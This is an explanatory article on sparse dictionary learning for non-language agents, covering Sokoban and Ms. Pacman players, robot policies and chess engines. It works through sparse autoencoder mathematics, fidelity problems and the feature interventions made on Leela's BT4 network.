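# Sparse dictionary learning on game-playing agents, robot policies and world models

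## What is a sparse dictionary, and why use one on an agent without language?

Sparse dictionary learning describes data as sums of a few reusable parts. The data are many lists of numbers, all of the same length. An algorithm searches for a set of directions, called the dictionary, from which it can rebuild almost any of the lists by adding a few directions together, each with its own weight. The method is called "sparse" because each list uses only a few directions, though the dictionary may hold thousands. Sparse dictionary learning predates its use on neural networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which helped bring the method to language models, cites a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field for it.

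Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers that are hard for a person to interpret. A dictionary fitted to these numbers splits them into candidate features, some of which may correspond to things a person can recognise. Most research using this method concerns language models. A smaller number of studies, nearly all from 2024 onwards, apply it to networks that act or predict rather than write: chess engines, players of video games and puzzles, robot controllers, and learned simulators of an environment. Many of these networks don't use language at all, and even those that read instructions output movements, so researchers can't use most of the usual methods for working out what a feature represents.

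### An agent and its activations

The puzzle game Sokoban is small enough to illustrate the basic terms. The player walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a version with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets.

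An agent is a network trained to choose actions in an environment such as this one. At every step it receives the board and returns a move: up, down, left or right. Its policy is the mapping from board to move, which in practice gives each of the four moves a probability. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try moves and a training algorithm adjusts the network to favour the ones that led to reward. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced the network design that later Sokoban studies examined, gives the agent 10 points for completing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It subtracts 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

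Many agents also produce a value estimate, a forecast of the reward still to come. With one box left to place and twenty steps to go, the remaining reward is 10 + 1 − 0.20 = 10.80. Training normally discounts distant reward. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses a discount factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward about 23 steps away counts for half its full value.

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change, often given an action. For Sokoban, it would take a board and the move "right" and return the next board. Some agents contain a separate world model. MuZero, which Bush and colleagues use for comparison, picks its moves by searching through the futures its world model predicts. The Sokoban agent has no separate world model, but Bush and colleagues found evidence that it still plans ahead.

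An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Each main layer of the Sokoban agent has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one value per square. A 10-by-10 board, including the outer wall, therefore gives 3,200 numbers per layer, or 32 per square. Some of these channels are easy to read. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), certain channels take high values along the route where the agent will push a box, with separate channels for separate directions. Few networks have channels this easy to read, and nobody knows in advance which ones do.

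### Probes need labels first

The older way to find out what an activation contains is to use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a human-labelled concept from the activation. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

Bush and colleagues chose two concepts that a planner might use in Sokoban. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The right value can't be determined from the board alone because it depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled each square at each step in hindsight. They then trained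 probes, which are small classifiers, to predict these labels from the network's activations. The probe for one square has only 160 weights (32 channels times five values). For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the raw board. The probes on the activations did far better, which is good evidence that the network had already computed the answers and the probes only read them off.

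Someone had to think of the two concepts before any of this could start. If the agent also tracked, say, which regions of the board were already lost, these probes would never have shown it. Probes also don't explain how the network uses the information they find in a layer to produce an output, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Dictionaries share this weakness, but they don't require a list of concepts, which is why Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, prefers them to probes when searching for new strategic concepts.

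Sparse dictionaries are useful for fewer tasks than early enthusiasm suggested. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed the method's published failures on language models and found that they cluster in tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier trained on dictionary features did no better than one trained directly on the model's activations. This is to be expected, because a reconstruction from a few features carries less information than the original activations. The method succeeded in tasks where the researcher didn't know the concept in advance. For an agent, this suggests training a probe to test whether a chess network represents a check to the king, and fitting a dictionary when nobody has a list of concepts to look for.

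### Superposition

Examining the individual numbers in a layer is simpler than learning a sparse dictionary, but it works only sometimes, as in the Sokoban channels. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with D numbers has room for only D directions at right angles to one another. The network can still give each of M features its own direction, with M much larger than D, if the directions overlap a little. Each number then mixes parts of many features, and each feature is spread over many numbers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of a robot's gripper action, which is spread over several numbers in a layer.

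When two overlapping features are active together, each interferes with reading the other. Overlap is therefore useful only if most features are inactive most of the time, so that this interference is rare. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, chose the arcade game Ms. Pacman partly because a player might want to track many things in it, but few of them matter at any given moment.

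Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small networks built for the purpose. It remains a hypothesis for large trained networks, and whether it occurs in a particular game-playing agent is unknown until somebody checks. A network gains less from overlapping its features when it has few to store or when many are active at once.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The standard tool for fitting a dictionary to a network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained while the agent stays frozen. Here h denotes one activation, a list of d numbers.

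The encoder turns h into a code f, with one number for each of m features:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

Here W_e is a table of weights, b_e is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature is active on this input if its number in f is positive, and that number is its strength.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one direction of the dictionary, so this line multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results.

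Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following quantity small on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The term on the left is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The term on the right is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty. It uses the sum of the feature strengths as a workable substitute for the number of active features. Penalizing that number directly would be ideal, but it changes in whole-number jumps, so the training algorithm would have no slope to follow. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy worse.

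Poupart's chess dictionary has 2,048 features for activations of 256 numbers. An average of 73 features, or 3.5% of the dictionary, are active at a time, and the reconstruction captures 81% of the variance in the activations. A dictionary need not be larger than the layer. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used one feature per dimension of the layer for one robot policy and eight per dimension for another.

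### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a layer with only two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose the activation is (0, 0.866). This is half of A plus one whole B: 0.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0, 0.866). Someone who read the layer one number at a time would miss feature A, because the first number is 0 even though A lies along that axis and is active at 0.5. B contributes −0.5 to the same coordinate and cancels A's contribution, which is an example of the interference that comes with superposition.

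The weights are not unique. A, B and C add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three weights doesn't change the result. The codes (0.5, 1, 0), (1.5, 2, 1) and (10.5, 11, 10) all have zero reconstruction loss, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The sum of the weights is 1.5 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0. A negative t would make C's weight negative, which ReLU doesn't allow.

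The ban on negative strengths affects the answer. Without it, t = −0.5 would give half of B minus half of C, which also equals (0, 0.866) but has a total size of 1 instead of 1.5. An analyst would then report that B and C were active and A was not. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so the choice between them depends on the method's rule about negative strengths, not on the activation.

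The penalty also distorts the strengths. With λ = 0.1, the code with the lowest total loss is 0.4 of A and 0.9 of B. The copy is then slightly off, at (−0.05, 0.779), which adds 0.01 to the reconstruction loss, but the penalty falls from 0.15 to 0.13. Sawant and Krejčí list this effect, known as shrinkage, among the shortcomings of the L1 penalty. Training could also halve the penalty without changing the copy, by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength. Poupart prevented this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

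This arithmetic assumes the best possible code for each activation. A real encoder computes every strength in a single pass, without searching, so it only approximates that code.

### TopK, BatchTopK and dead features

A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and limits the number of active features directly, by keeping the K largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. In the example above, K = 2 excludes every code with t above zero, because those need all three features, and it does not shrink the strengths 0.5 and 1. K = 1 would be too strict, because the best copy from a single direction is 0.75 of B, with a squared error of about 0.19. Much of the work on agents uses this version. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot policies, sets K to 64 in a dictionary of 2,048 features.

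A fixed K assigns the same number of features to every input, whether it is simple or complex. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the n × K largest strengths across a batch of n activations. With four boards and K = 2, for example, the method keeps eight strengths in total, so a nearly solved board might use one feature and a complicated one four. A running policy processes one input at a time, with no batch to compare it against, so after training the method uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is the average, over batches, of the smallest strength kept.

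Some features end up dead whatever the rule, meaning they never, or almost never, become active. Definitions vary, which matters when comparing counts. Poupart counts a feature as dead if it is active on fewer than 0.1% of samples, while DuPlessie counts features that were never active in 2,500 games. Many researchers, including Jin and colleagues, add a term to the training objective to bring dead features back into use.

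### Transcoders and non-negative matrix factorisation

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. A transcoder's features therefore describe a step of computation, while an autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point in the network.

Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, is older and simpler. It takes a table of activations, with one row per sample, and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One holds a few parts, and the other records how much of each part every sample contains. Because parts can only be added, they tend to look like pieces of a whole. *Understanding RL Vision* used NMF on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun and obtained parts that respond to objects in the game. NMF normally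 looks for fewer parts than the layer has channels, so it compresses the activations and doesn't help with a layer that holds more features than dimensions.

### What counts as one sample

The equations above don't define what counts as one activation. In a language model, a fairly natural choice is one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). For an agent there are several options, and the choice determines what a feature can mean.

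When a network takes a board as input, each training sample for the autoencoder often comes from a single square. In the Sokoban study that used a discount of 0.97, the researchers fed the 32 numbers at each square to a TopK autoencoder and tried dictionaries 16 to 64 times that size. Every feature then has a strength at every square and can be drawn as a 10-by-10 map. Poupart did the same with the squares of the chessboard. Such autoencoders are called "1x1 convolutional" because applying the same encoder to each square separately is equivalent to a convolution with a 1-by-1 window. This method yields a hundred training samples from one Sokoban board, and the resulting maps are easy to compare with the game. However, because the encoder processes each square separately, it can detect a relation between distant pieces only if the network has already represented that relation at a single square.

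There is some evidence that little is lost this way in the Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes on single squares and another on 3-by-3 patches, and the 3-by-3 probes did only slightly better. The larger patch helped much more when the probes were trained on the raw board, where the network had not yet gathered information from surrounding squares.

A vision-language-action (VLA) robot policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. At each time step it produces one vector for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming movement. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* fits one dictionary to all these vectors, keeping them separate. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* averages over the image patches and keeps one vector per time step. A single vector per step is convenient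 for predicting whether a run will fail, but it cannot show where in the image a feature was active.

Averaging can also remove information the policy needs to act. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied the robot policy π0.5, which uses 50 positions for its upcoming movements. When they averaged over those positions before fitting the dictionary and then wrote the reconstruction back into the network, the share of tasks the robot completed fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The reconstruction still explained more than 95% of the variance, but by their account the average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, worked equally well with averaged and separate vectors.

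Other agents have one obvious vector to use. DuPlessie took the 512 numbers in the second-to-last layer of the Ms. Pacman agent from each frame on which the agent chose a move. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies agents that place shapes into buckets under a hidden rule, uses the vector at the point where the network makes its decision.

None of these designs handles time well. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the BatchTopK objective in effect treats the codes of different samples as independent. Neighbouring frames of a game or a robot's movement are strongly dependent, but an ordinary autoencoder can't use their order. Grant and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a training term that compares the codes of adjacent time steps. The similarity of neighbouring codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997, where 1 means identical direction, but the results got worse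 on every model. When codes barely change from one step to the next, it is hard to tell from them when a gripper closes.

### Data from the agent's own behaviour

A dictionary for a language model can be trained on any large collection of text. For an agent, the samples usually come from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy in its environment. DuPlessie recorded 20,000 games from each trained agent, after switching off the random moves it had sometimes made during training to explore. The games still varied because the environment repeated the agent's previous move a quarter of the time. Jin and colleagues recorded 50 runs of each robot task. Chess is a partial exception because large archives of games exist. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. It used three months of rated games from the website Lichess, which were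 also in the network's training data.

Rollout data shows the network in the situations it actually encounters. But a dictionary can only contain features for states that occur in the recordings, and a competent agent rarely visits the states in which it would fail. Studying rare errors therefore requires recordings that include some.

### Why a good copy can still be a bad one

Reconstruction loss measures how close the copy ĥ is to the activation h, but not whether the network still works with the copy. To test fidelity, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction at every step while the agent runs and record how well the agent performs. Jin and colleagues report this as a success rate over whole robot tasks.

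A dictionary can do well on one measure and badly on the other because the loss weights every direction in the layer equally. A large, steady component can account for much of the variance without affecting the next move, so a dictionary that reconstructs it well gets a good score. The same dictionary may drop a small component that the choice between pushing a box left and pushing it up depends on. One can check for this without running the agent, by comparing its output scores with and without the reconstruction. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) does so for networks that play a bargaining game and the card game Goofspiel. A changed training procedure raised the share of variance preserved in the output scores from 0.88 to 0.91 in bargaining and from 0.77 to 0.86 in Goofspiel. For the shape-sorting agents, the researchers addressed the problem during training by adding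 a term that requires the sparse code to predict the agent's scores for its possible actions.

A reconstruction that closely matches an agent's single decisions can still fail over a whole episode, because errors accumulate. If the reconstruction changes the chosen move on 1% of steps, the chance that no move changes in a 120-step Sokoban episode is 0.99^120, or about 30%. Some changed moves will be harmless, but others, such as pushing a box into a corner, cannot be undone. Each changed move also takes the agent to a state it would not otherwise have reached, where the activations may be unlike the encoder's training data and be reconstructed less accurately. A language model that picks a slightly different word can often recover in the next sentence, but Jin and colleagues found that a robot policy completed no tasks when run with a reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance.

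Fidelity matters because researchers test what a feature does by removing it (ablation) or scaling its strength up or down (steering) and watching the behaviour. If the reconstruction already ruins the behaviour, they cannot tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by keeping the original activation and adding only the change that the edit causes. For a feature with strength f and direction v, scaling by a factor α means adding (α − 1) f v to the activation, so α = 0 removes the feature and α = 1 changes nothing. This protects the behaviour by keeping whatever the dictionary failed to capture, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour depends on that part.

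### No text to read and no vocabulary

Fitting a dictionary produces features that have numbers but no names. Researchers have two standard ways to name the features of a language model. The first is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes how a second language model can read these passages and propose a label. Peng and colleagues add a check on the label, in which a language model marks other passages for the proposed concept and the researcher measures how well the marks agree with the feature's activity. The second is the logit lens, which projects the feature's direction inside the network onto the vocabulary and lists the words that the direction makes more likely.

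Neither carries over well to an agent. Its inputs are boards, frames or camera images, and there is no large annotated collection to check a label against. Its outputs are moves or motor commands, which, as Jin and colleagues note, belong to a control space rather than a vocabulary. Researchers can still project a feature onto the available actions, but this reveals little when there are few of them. The Sokoban agent has four moves, and the Ms. Pacman agent has nine joystick positions. Leela Chess Zero, the engine that Poupart studied, has 1,858 encoded moves, but even there a projection can show that a feature favours a certain rook move without showing whether the reason is an attack, a defence or a trade. Researchers have to look at boards and videos instead, or match features against recorded events and known quantities.

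The method is therefore label-free only in the fitting, where no human concept enters the loss. People still rely on human concepts to name the features, and often to choose which dictionary to keep. For the Sokoban agent, the researchers trained many autoencoders and kept those that explained more than 90% of the variance and whose features looked interpretable on visual inspection. *Playing Dumb* notes that reconstruction loss alone does not show whether a dictionary captures the structure of chess, and compares its candidates by how well single features match 93 labelled chess concepts. This is a sensible way to avoid a useless dictionary, but it favours dictionaries that repeat what chess players already have words for, because a feature they have no word for does not raise the score.

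## What do dictionaries find in chess engines?

Chess is convenient for testing whether features are named correctly, because a short program can check many facts about a position, such as whether a pawn attacks a knight, and players have spent centuries naming strategic ideas. However, researchers have fitted dictionaries to two kinds of chess network, and the same feature means something different in each.

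AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by self-play, playing against copies of themselves and training on the results. The Maia networks learned from human games to predict the move that a person of a given strength would make, including mistakes. If a dictionary for a self-play network contains a feature for forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, that feature cannot be a copy of human habits, because the training included no human games. The same feature in a Maia network may exist only because people notice forks and play accordingly.

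### AlphaZero in 36 parts per layer

Researchers decomposed chess networks without labels before they used sparse autoencoders to do so. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) relied mainly on probes for human concepts. They worried that probes would miss anything outside their list of concepts, so they also applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which needs no list.

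AlphaZero's network has 20 main blocks, each producing 256 channels on the 8-by-8 board. The researchers collected activations from 10,000 positions and treated each square as one sample of 256 numbers. They approximated the samples from each block with a shared set of 36 parts, giving 720 parts in total. To interpret a part, they plotted how strongly it appeared on each square of 50 randomly chosen boards.

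A few parts were easy to interpret. One set follows the diagonal moves available to the player. In the first block it covers only moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appear in later blocks. This fits the network's design, in which each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so tracing a bishop's path across the board takes several blocks. A part in the third block grows stronger with the number of opposing pieces that can move to a square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the player. On one board it was strong on d2, where the opponent had left a queen undefended.

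McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the parts in later blocks. They suggested that 36 might be the wrong number of parts, that the values stored at a square might no longer describe that square, or that some parts might be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. The parts they could name mostly concern where pieces can move and what they can capture. Any network that plays legal and sensible chess has to compute these things, so finding them is only weak evidence that AlphaZero shares human ideas of strategy. McGrath and colleagues consider an interpretation definitive only after someone has tested it quantitatively, ideally by changing the input and checking that the part responds as its name predicts. Their own examples did not meet this standard.

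### Comparing good and bad continuations

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Poupart wanted to find features of its plans, which a dictionary fitted to single positions might miss. From a starting position, he generated two continuations, one following the engine's preferred moves and one excluding them. Each training sample joined the activation at the starting position to an activation a few moves later. Schut and colleagues had used similar pairs to train probes, in work where they went on to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

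Poupart divided the dictionary into shared features, c, and differentiating features, d. With a plus sign for the good continuation and a minus sign for the bad one, the training objective included this contrastive loss, summed over all features:

|c⁺ − c⁻| + |d⁺ × d⁻|

If a shared feature has strength 3 on the good continuation and 1 on the bad one, the penalty is the difference, 2, so equal strengths incur no penalty. For a differentiating feature with the same strengths, the penalty is the product, 3 × 1 = 3, which falls to zero if either strength is zero. Training therefore pushes the shared features to describe what the two continuations have in common, mainly the starting position, and each differentiating feature to be active on only one side. Poupart also added a term that rewarded differentiating features that a linear probe could use to distinguish good continuations from bad ones.

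Poupart then looked at the boards on which individual features were most active. One feature seemed to concern the safety of pieces. On one board it was active on the king, on a safe square for it and on the path between them. Another seemed to concern rook threats, and was active on a square from which a rook could give check and on a knight that a rook could take. Poupart calls these examples "cherry-picked". He based each interpretation on a few of the 16 boards with the highest activation. He did not measure how often the feature was active on boards that do not fit the interpretation, or test how removing the feature affects the engine's moves.

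Poupart tested whether the division into two groups had worked by training a classifier on each group separately to tell good continuations from bad ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.537 for the shared features and 0.566 for the differentiating features. Poupart writes that the shared features did better, which contradicts his own table. The difference is small, and all the features together reached only 0.578. Random guessing would score 0.5 if good and bad samples were equally common.

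This result is weak, given that training had pushed the features towards this task. One possible reason is that each sample describes a single square, and many squares look the same whether the plan is good or bad. But other features clearly had nothing to do with plans. One was active mostly on the corner square a1, and some responded to a single continuation, like entries in a lookup table. The study shows that a contrastive dictionary can be trained on a chess engine, but gives little reason to believe that the differentiating features capture what makes a plan good.

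### A dictionary for every layer of Leela

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive study of a chess engine so far. It decomposes BT4, a newer Leela network. BT4 is a transformer with 15 layers that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between squares, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each square separately. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves, but BT4 plays well without search. It solved 99.6% of checkmate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of checkmate-in-five puzzles. It also won all five games against a player with an Elo rating above 2100, on a scale that runs from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest.

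Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP. Attention needed a different tool, low-rank sparse attention. Each of its features reads a single number v_j from every square j and combines these numbers into a strength z_i for square i:

z_i = A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_i64 v_64

The weight A_ij sets how much square j contributes to a feature's strength on square i. Because that strength is a sum over squares, researchers can see which squares it came from. If a feature is active on h7 and most of the sum comes from d3, the feature carries information from d3 to h7.

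Each module has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. With two modules in each of 15 layers, there are 491,520 features in total. The training data came from human games on Lichess, so the dictionary covers the kinds of positions people reach, although BT4 itself learned from self-play.

The reconstructions explain more than 60% of the variance in every module, with the lowest values for attention in the middle layers. The dictionary may therefore leave out much of the computation. Lin and colleagues do not report how well BT4 plays with all its modules replaced. Their interventions keep the original activations and change only the contribution of the chosen features.

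#### What three players made of the features

Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored a sample of features from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning how well the boards that activate a feature fit a common pattern. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and MLP neurons 2.05. The players saw the attention features without their source squares, so that they could not tell the types apart. Leaving out the squares may have lowered the attention features' score.

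The same players also rated complexity, giving transcoder features an average of 2.25, attention features 2.54 and neurons 1.45. The typical feature was thus consistent but fairly simple. A high consistency score means that people can see a pattern in the boards, but BT4 may not use that pattern to choose a move.

#### Rules for checking the names

Lin and colleagues went further than earlier work on chess engines by turning some feature names into rules that a program can check. For a feature named "opponent's knight", the rule is that it should be active on squares occupied by an opponent's knight. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of fitting squares on which the feature is active. To reduce noise, they counted a feature as active only where its strength exceeded 10% of its maximum. The table gives nine of their 21 examples.

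| Name of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture an opponent's piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Target square of the preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Own queen or rook can give check from here | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
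| Square of the same colour as the own king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of the preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The researchers selected these 21 features because they could interpret them. They make up about one in 23,000 of the dictionary's features, so their scores don't indicate how many of the others have a clear meaning. Lin and colleagues report that some features remain difficult to interpret.

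Recall is below 50% for ten of the 21 features. It is lowest for the feature that marks the starting square of the preferred move. When this feature is active, it is on the right square 88% of the time, but it is inactive on more than 98% of starting squares, so BT4 must represent those squares in some other way. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one broad concept among several narrower features. For example, a starting-square feature might respond only to certain pieces or kinds of move.

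That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the name is too broad. Confirming it would require stating the narrower rule and showing that the feature follows it. High precision is not enough, because several descriptions may fit the same small set of squares. Precision also depends on how common the named case is. Half the squares on a chessboard have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active on random squares would reach 50% precision on that rule, but far less on the rule for an opponent's knight.

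Writing such rules by hand is slow. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* instead scores dictionaries against about 1,000 board properties that a program can compute. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) use language models to discover reusable concepts of this kind.

### A missed checkmate

The main test of whether the named features affect BT4's play uses a single position, in which White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A white bishop on d3 guards h7, so the black king cannot take the queen. Black has a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 blocks its path to h7.

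BT4 gave the checkmate a probability of 28.75%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. This failure is unusual because the network solves 99.6% of such puzzles. Lin and colleagues altered different features and measured how the checkmate's probability changed.

| Change to the network | Probability of checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
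| Block three features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.35% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those features | 0.7% |
| Copy the "opponent's rook coverage" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |

#### The bishop's support

Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and get much of their strength from the bishop's square. Cutting that connection lowered the probability of the checkmate by 5.4 percentage points. The drop fits the interpretation, since the queen needs the bishop's support, but the effect is modest.

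Lin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, with several layers carrying similar information. The three features do write to the network in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 means identical and random pairs average 0.17. They then tried a stronger intervention, subtracting each feature's contribution twice, which lowered the probability to 0.7%. Subtracting a contribution once removes it, but subtracting it twice leaves an equally large contribution in the opposite direction. The drop to 0.7% therefore shows that BT4 is sensitive to this direction, but not that the checkmate normally depends on these three features to that extent.

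#### A rook that does not defend

Another feature marks squares that an opponent's rook defends along its row. In this position, it was active on g7, where the rook protects the knight, and inactive on h7, which the rook cannot reach. The researchers copied the feature's strength from g7 to h7. If this description of the feature is right, BT4 should then behave as though the rook defended h7, making it a mistake to take the pawn there. After the change, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.32%.

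This is better evidence for a name than an ablation would be, because the name predicted a specific change on a specific square. Other changes also fit. Four features on h7 fell to zero, including one for a queen attack supported along a diagonal and one for a knight blocking a rook's defence. However, Lin and colleagues do not report the effect of copying a similarly strong but unrelated feature to h7, which might also have disrupted the attack. The rule printed for this feature in their table of names also refers to an opponent's knight instead of a rook. That is probably a mistake, since a knight does not defend squares along a row, but it makes the published precision of 99.3% harder to check.

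#### The pawn on g2

The largest effect came from a feature that marks the player's own pawns. Removing this feature on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that resulted from removing the pawn itself from the board. This is good evidence that the feature encodes the pawn's presence on g2.

It is less clear why that pawn should matter to a checkmate on the other side of the board. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes the position look secure and biases the network towards cautious moves, which they call "defensive fixation". The pawn protects the white queen on h3. Without the pawn feature, a feature for queen exchanges, whose strength correlates with whether the queen is protected, became 37% weaker. A feature for threats from an opposing rook or queen also changed.

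Changing these intermediate features directly, however, had much smaller effects than removing the pawn feature. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature's contribution raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points. It also raised the probability of the queen capture on d7 by 2 points, whereas removing the pawn feature had cut it from 26.1% to 0.28%. Copying the threat feature to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%, but removing the pawn feature had lowered it to 1.2%. Most of the pawn feature's effect must therefore bypass these intermediate features.

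Removing the pawn feature changed the scores of the checkmate and both rival moves. BT4 gives each move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, so a move can become more likely because its rivals' scores fall. The checkmate's score rose from 2.04 to 3.53, which alone would have brought its probability to about 64%. The scores of the two rival moves fell, which alone would have brought the checkmate's probability to about 72%. "Defensive fixation" is a possible description of this pattern, but the interventions do not establish it as the cause.

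### Do rival moves depend on different features?

Lin and colleagues also used interventions to map the features behind each move. They removed each active feature in turn, recorded how much the probability of the move changed, and kept the features with the largest effects. They then linked two of these features if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than 10%. They call the result a reasoning pathway. The effect of a feature on a move was nearly proportional to the size of the intervention, so the ranking should not depend much on the choice to remove features completely.

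They compared the pathways of the two most likely moves in a position by taking the 100 most influential features for each move and dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. For randomly chosen features, it was 0.17%. The pathways are mostly separate, but their average overlap is about 40 times what chance would produce.

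In positions where BT4 strongly favoured one move, the overlap was only 1.63%. Removing a feature in these positions changed later features on the same pathway by 67.1% on average and features on the rival pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel, through largely independent computations.

There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, BT4's final layer computes a move's score from the activations at its starting and target squares, so moves between different squares will tend to depend on different activations whatever the earlier layers do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this connection and found that the influential features gather on those two squares in the later layers. Second, they counted BT4 as confident when the probabilities of its top two moves differed by at least 80 percentage points, so the second move can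 have a probability of at most 10%. Elsewhere they mostly study moves above 25% because, they write, less likely moves are more affected by noise. A noisy ranking of features for the second move would lower the overlap even if the two computations had much in common.

Individual pathways can still suggest what to test next. In one position, BT4 correctly sacrificed a knight on g6 to prepare a checkmate by the rook on h4. The pathway for the knight move included a group of features for rook attacks that were active on h4. These features had some effect on the sacrifice, since a feature enters the pathway only if removing it changes the probability of the move. A reasonable interpretation is that they represent the planned checkmate, because h4 matters only on the following move. Even if BT4 looks ahead in this way, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*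 (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

### Networks that imitate people

Two further studies found chess features in networks trained on human games. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that, like BT4, keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. They trained one version, Leela-CF, on games Leela played against itself, and another, MAIA-3, to predict human moves. They fitted a dictionary only to an early version of MAIA-3, so the features they found are not evidence about Leela-CF, even though the two networks share a design.

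The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, a feature found in one layer can also help predict the output of a later one. They lacked the computing power to cover all eight of MAIA-3's layers, so they chose the fourth and fifth, which early trials suggested were the easiest to interpret. Many of the 8,192 features seemed to correspond to tactical patterns such as forks and pins. (A pinned piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.) The strongest activations fell on the squares involved in the tactic, and some features that made no sense from the boards alone became clear once the researchers saw which squares activated them.

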